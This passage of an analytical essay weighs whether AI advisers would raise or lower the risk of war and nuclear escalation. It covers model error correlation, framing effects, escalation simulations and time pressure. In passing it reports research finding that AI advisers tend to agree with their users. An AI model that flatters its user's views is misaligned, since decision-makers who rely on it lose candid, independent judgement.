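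Averaging repeated answers can reduce noise, an advantage over a biased leader whose errors all lean the same way. But Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model. At that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of copies would reduce a spread of 0.30 only to about 0.25.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model counts every failed bargain as equally bad. If AI advice cut the chance of war from 32% to 17% but made the average war 1.9 times as destructive, the expected harm would stay about the same. AI could make wars more destructive by speeding up strikes, or by shutting down talks that might have ended the fighting early.

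Whether the new errors outweigh the old biases depends partly on how often people correct each before acting. Advisers know their president's prejudices and can sometimes argue against them, while reviewers may catch a smaller share of a model's errors than of a colleague's. However, a government can test a model for a bias thousands of times before a crisis, which it can't do with a president.

Speed can change the number of crises as well as their outcome. Ten crises, each with a 32% chance of war, lead to 3.2 wars on average. If automated patrols and instant responses doubled the number of crises, 20 crises, each with a 17% chance of war, would lead to 3.4.

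Rare disasters are the hardest part to include in this comparison. Suppose that an ordinary war kills 10,000 people and a nuclear war kills 100 million. Cutting the chance of an ordinary war by 15 percentage points would save an average of 1,500 lives per crisis, but adding a 1 in 67,000 risk of nuclear war would cancel that gain. To show with 95% confidence that the added risk was below this level, a government would need to observe about 200,000 crises without a nuclear war, hundreds of times as many as are on record.

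Human leaders have not passed such a test either. Nearly eight decades without a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states cannot alone rule out an annual risk of almost 4%. AI advice might lower that risk by removing human mistakes or raise it by adding new ones. No record is long enough to show which, so arguments for either side have to rest on how particular errors arise.

### AI as a complement to human judgment

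Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a paper by Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who favour using AI to supplement human judgment rather than replace it. AI can analyse data without emotion and help leaders consider several possible motives for a rival's behaviour. But it cannot feel fear or trust, which affect leaders' decisions.

Their argument is strongest in the case of the spy plane lost over Cuba. A system asked for every plausible explanation would surely have included the possibility that local officers shot it down without authorisation. Kennedy could then have considered that possibility alongside his own fear of what would follow an air strike. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that an AI adviser can raise considerations its user has neglected, even if it tends to agree with the user.

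An AI system that only complements human judgment can still distort the choice. Post, Slovic and McDermott described a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win without nuclear weapons, then varied the nuclear options. When people saw a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians beside one that would kill two million, more of them were willing to use a nuclear weapon. Overall, 37.4% changed their preference when the less deadly strike became available. A decision-support system that adds a "limited" option might have the same effect on a president, who would still believe the decision was entirely human.

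The claim about fear is also weaker than it seems. A leader's fear is useful if it makes the consequences of war vivid, but an AI system can describe those consequences too. Nobody knows whether a description has the same effect on the person who gives the order, so for now Holmes and Wheeler are right that this person should stay involved.

### AI for exploring how crises escalate

Leo Keay makes a more optimistic case in an article for RUSI. Strategists know little about nuclear escalation because they have only a few historical crises and war games to learn from. Keay gives an AI model information about doctrine, history and the results of earlier exercises, then runs a simulated crisis hundreds of times under different conditions to find paths to escalation that planners have overlooked. Keay rejects using the results as predictions or letting machines make nuclear decisions.

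Officials often put too much probability on the first hypothesis they consider, a bias that researchers have measured. Friedman therefore recommends that analysts always consider more than one. Software can help by producing alternatives with little effort, and planners can examine them months before a crisis, when there is still time to reject bad ones.

But a large number of simulations can give false reassurance. A million runs of one model can show precisely what its assumptions imply without testing whether they are true. Keay reports that human exercises and separate political analysis agreed with the simulations about when states turn to nuclear weapons. This agreement is useful support, but the model had been exposed to material from such exercises, so the two sources were not fully independent. Detailed stories of war may also make war seem more likely than it is, as James Johnson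 has warned. Planners could counter this by asking for an equal number of scenarios in which the crisis ends peacefully.

### Why some expect more instability

AI Frontiers expects AI to make war more likely even if people keep control of nuclear weapons. One reason is that a rival's AI capabilities are much harder to estimate than the size of its fleet. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 large warships and Germany 17, and each side could count the other's, but governments can't count AI capabilities that way. Leaders may also believe that even a small lead in AI would be decisive, so a government that thinks it is ahead could feel invincible.

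In Fearon's model, this would increase both bias and spread. A delegate might replace its government's excessive faith in its generals with excessive faith in the delegate itself. McDermott makes a similar point about technology in general: if both sides think theirs is superior, at least one is wrong, and both are more willing to fight.

Lack of time is the other reason. AI Frontiers points out that some of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban crisis came in its first frantic days and leaders dropped them after discussion. It estimates that a president has traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. Faster weapons would encourage governments to rely on AI for analysis just when nobody has time to check it.

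These dangers are real, but much of the evidence for them consists of analogies with older arms races. The danger from faster missiles would remain even if every government banned AI advisers. If a president has eight minutes to decide, a good AI summary might be the only way to consider more than one explanation. The pessimists have a stronger case about AI delegates that shorten the time available when no missile is in the air, for example by reacting to a naval exercise within seconds.

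### Whether the answer depends on the task

The results above fit best with a fourth view, that AI helps with some tasks and does harm in others. Models forecast ordinary political events about as well as the best people, but resemble people much less once a simulated crisis is under way. Payne found that models showed human-like risk-taking in a border dispute but not when the same choice was presented as pure mathematics. Solopova and colleagues found that models agreed with people most about the wildfire and least about the Arctic dispute.

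A government that accepted this view could use a model to estimate probabilities, list alternative explanations and rehearse a crisis in advance. It would not use the model during sudden alarms or to choose between threatening and conceding. McDermott doubts that AI would decide better than people, but similarly suggests that leaders could practise with AI simulations and follow a checklist that made them state their values and consider other explanations before they could authorise a nuclear launch.

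The tasks do not stay separate, however. On Monday, when there are days to check its forecast, a model may estimate a 70% chance that the rival is bluffing. On Thursday night, an ambiguous radar track gives the president ten minutes to decide, and the 70% estimate is still in the briefing. The president then relies on it as one of the facts, even though the model was not used for the urgent decision.
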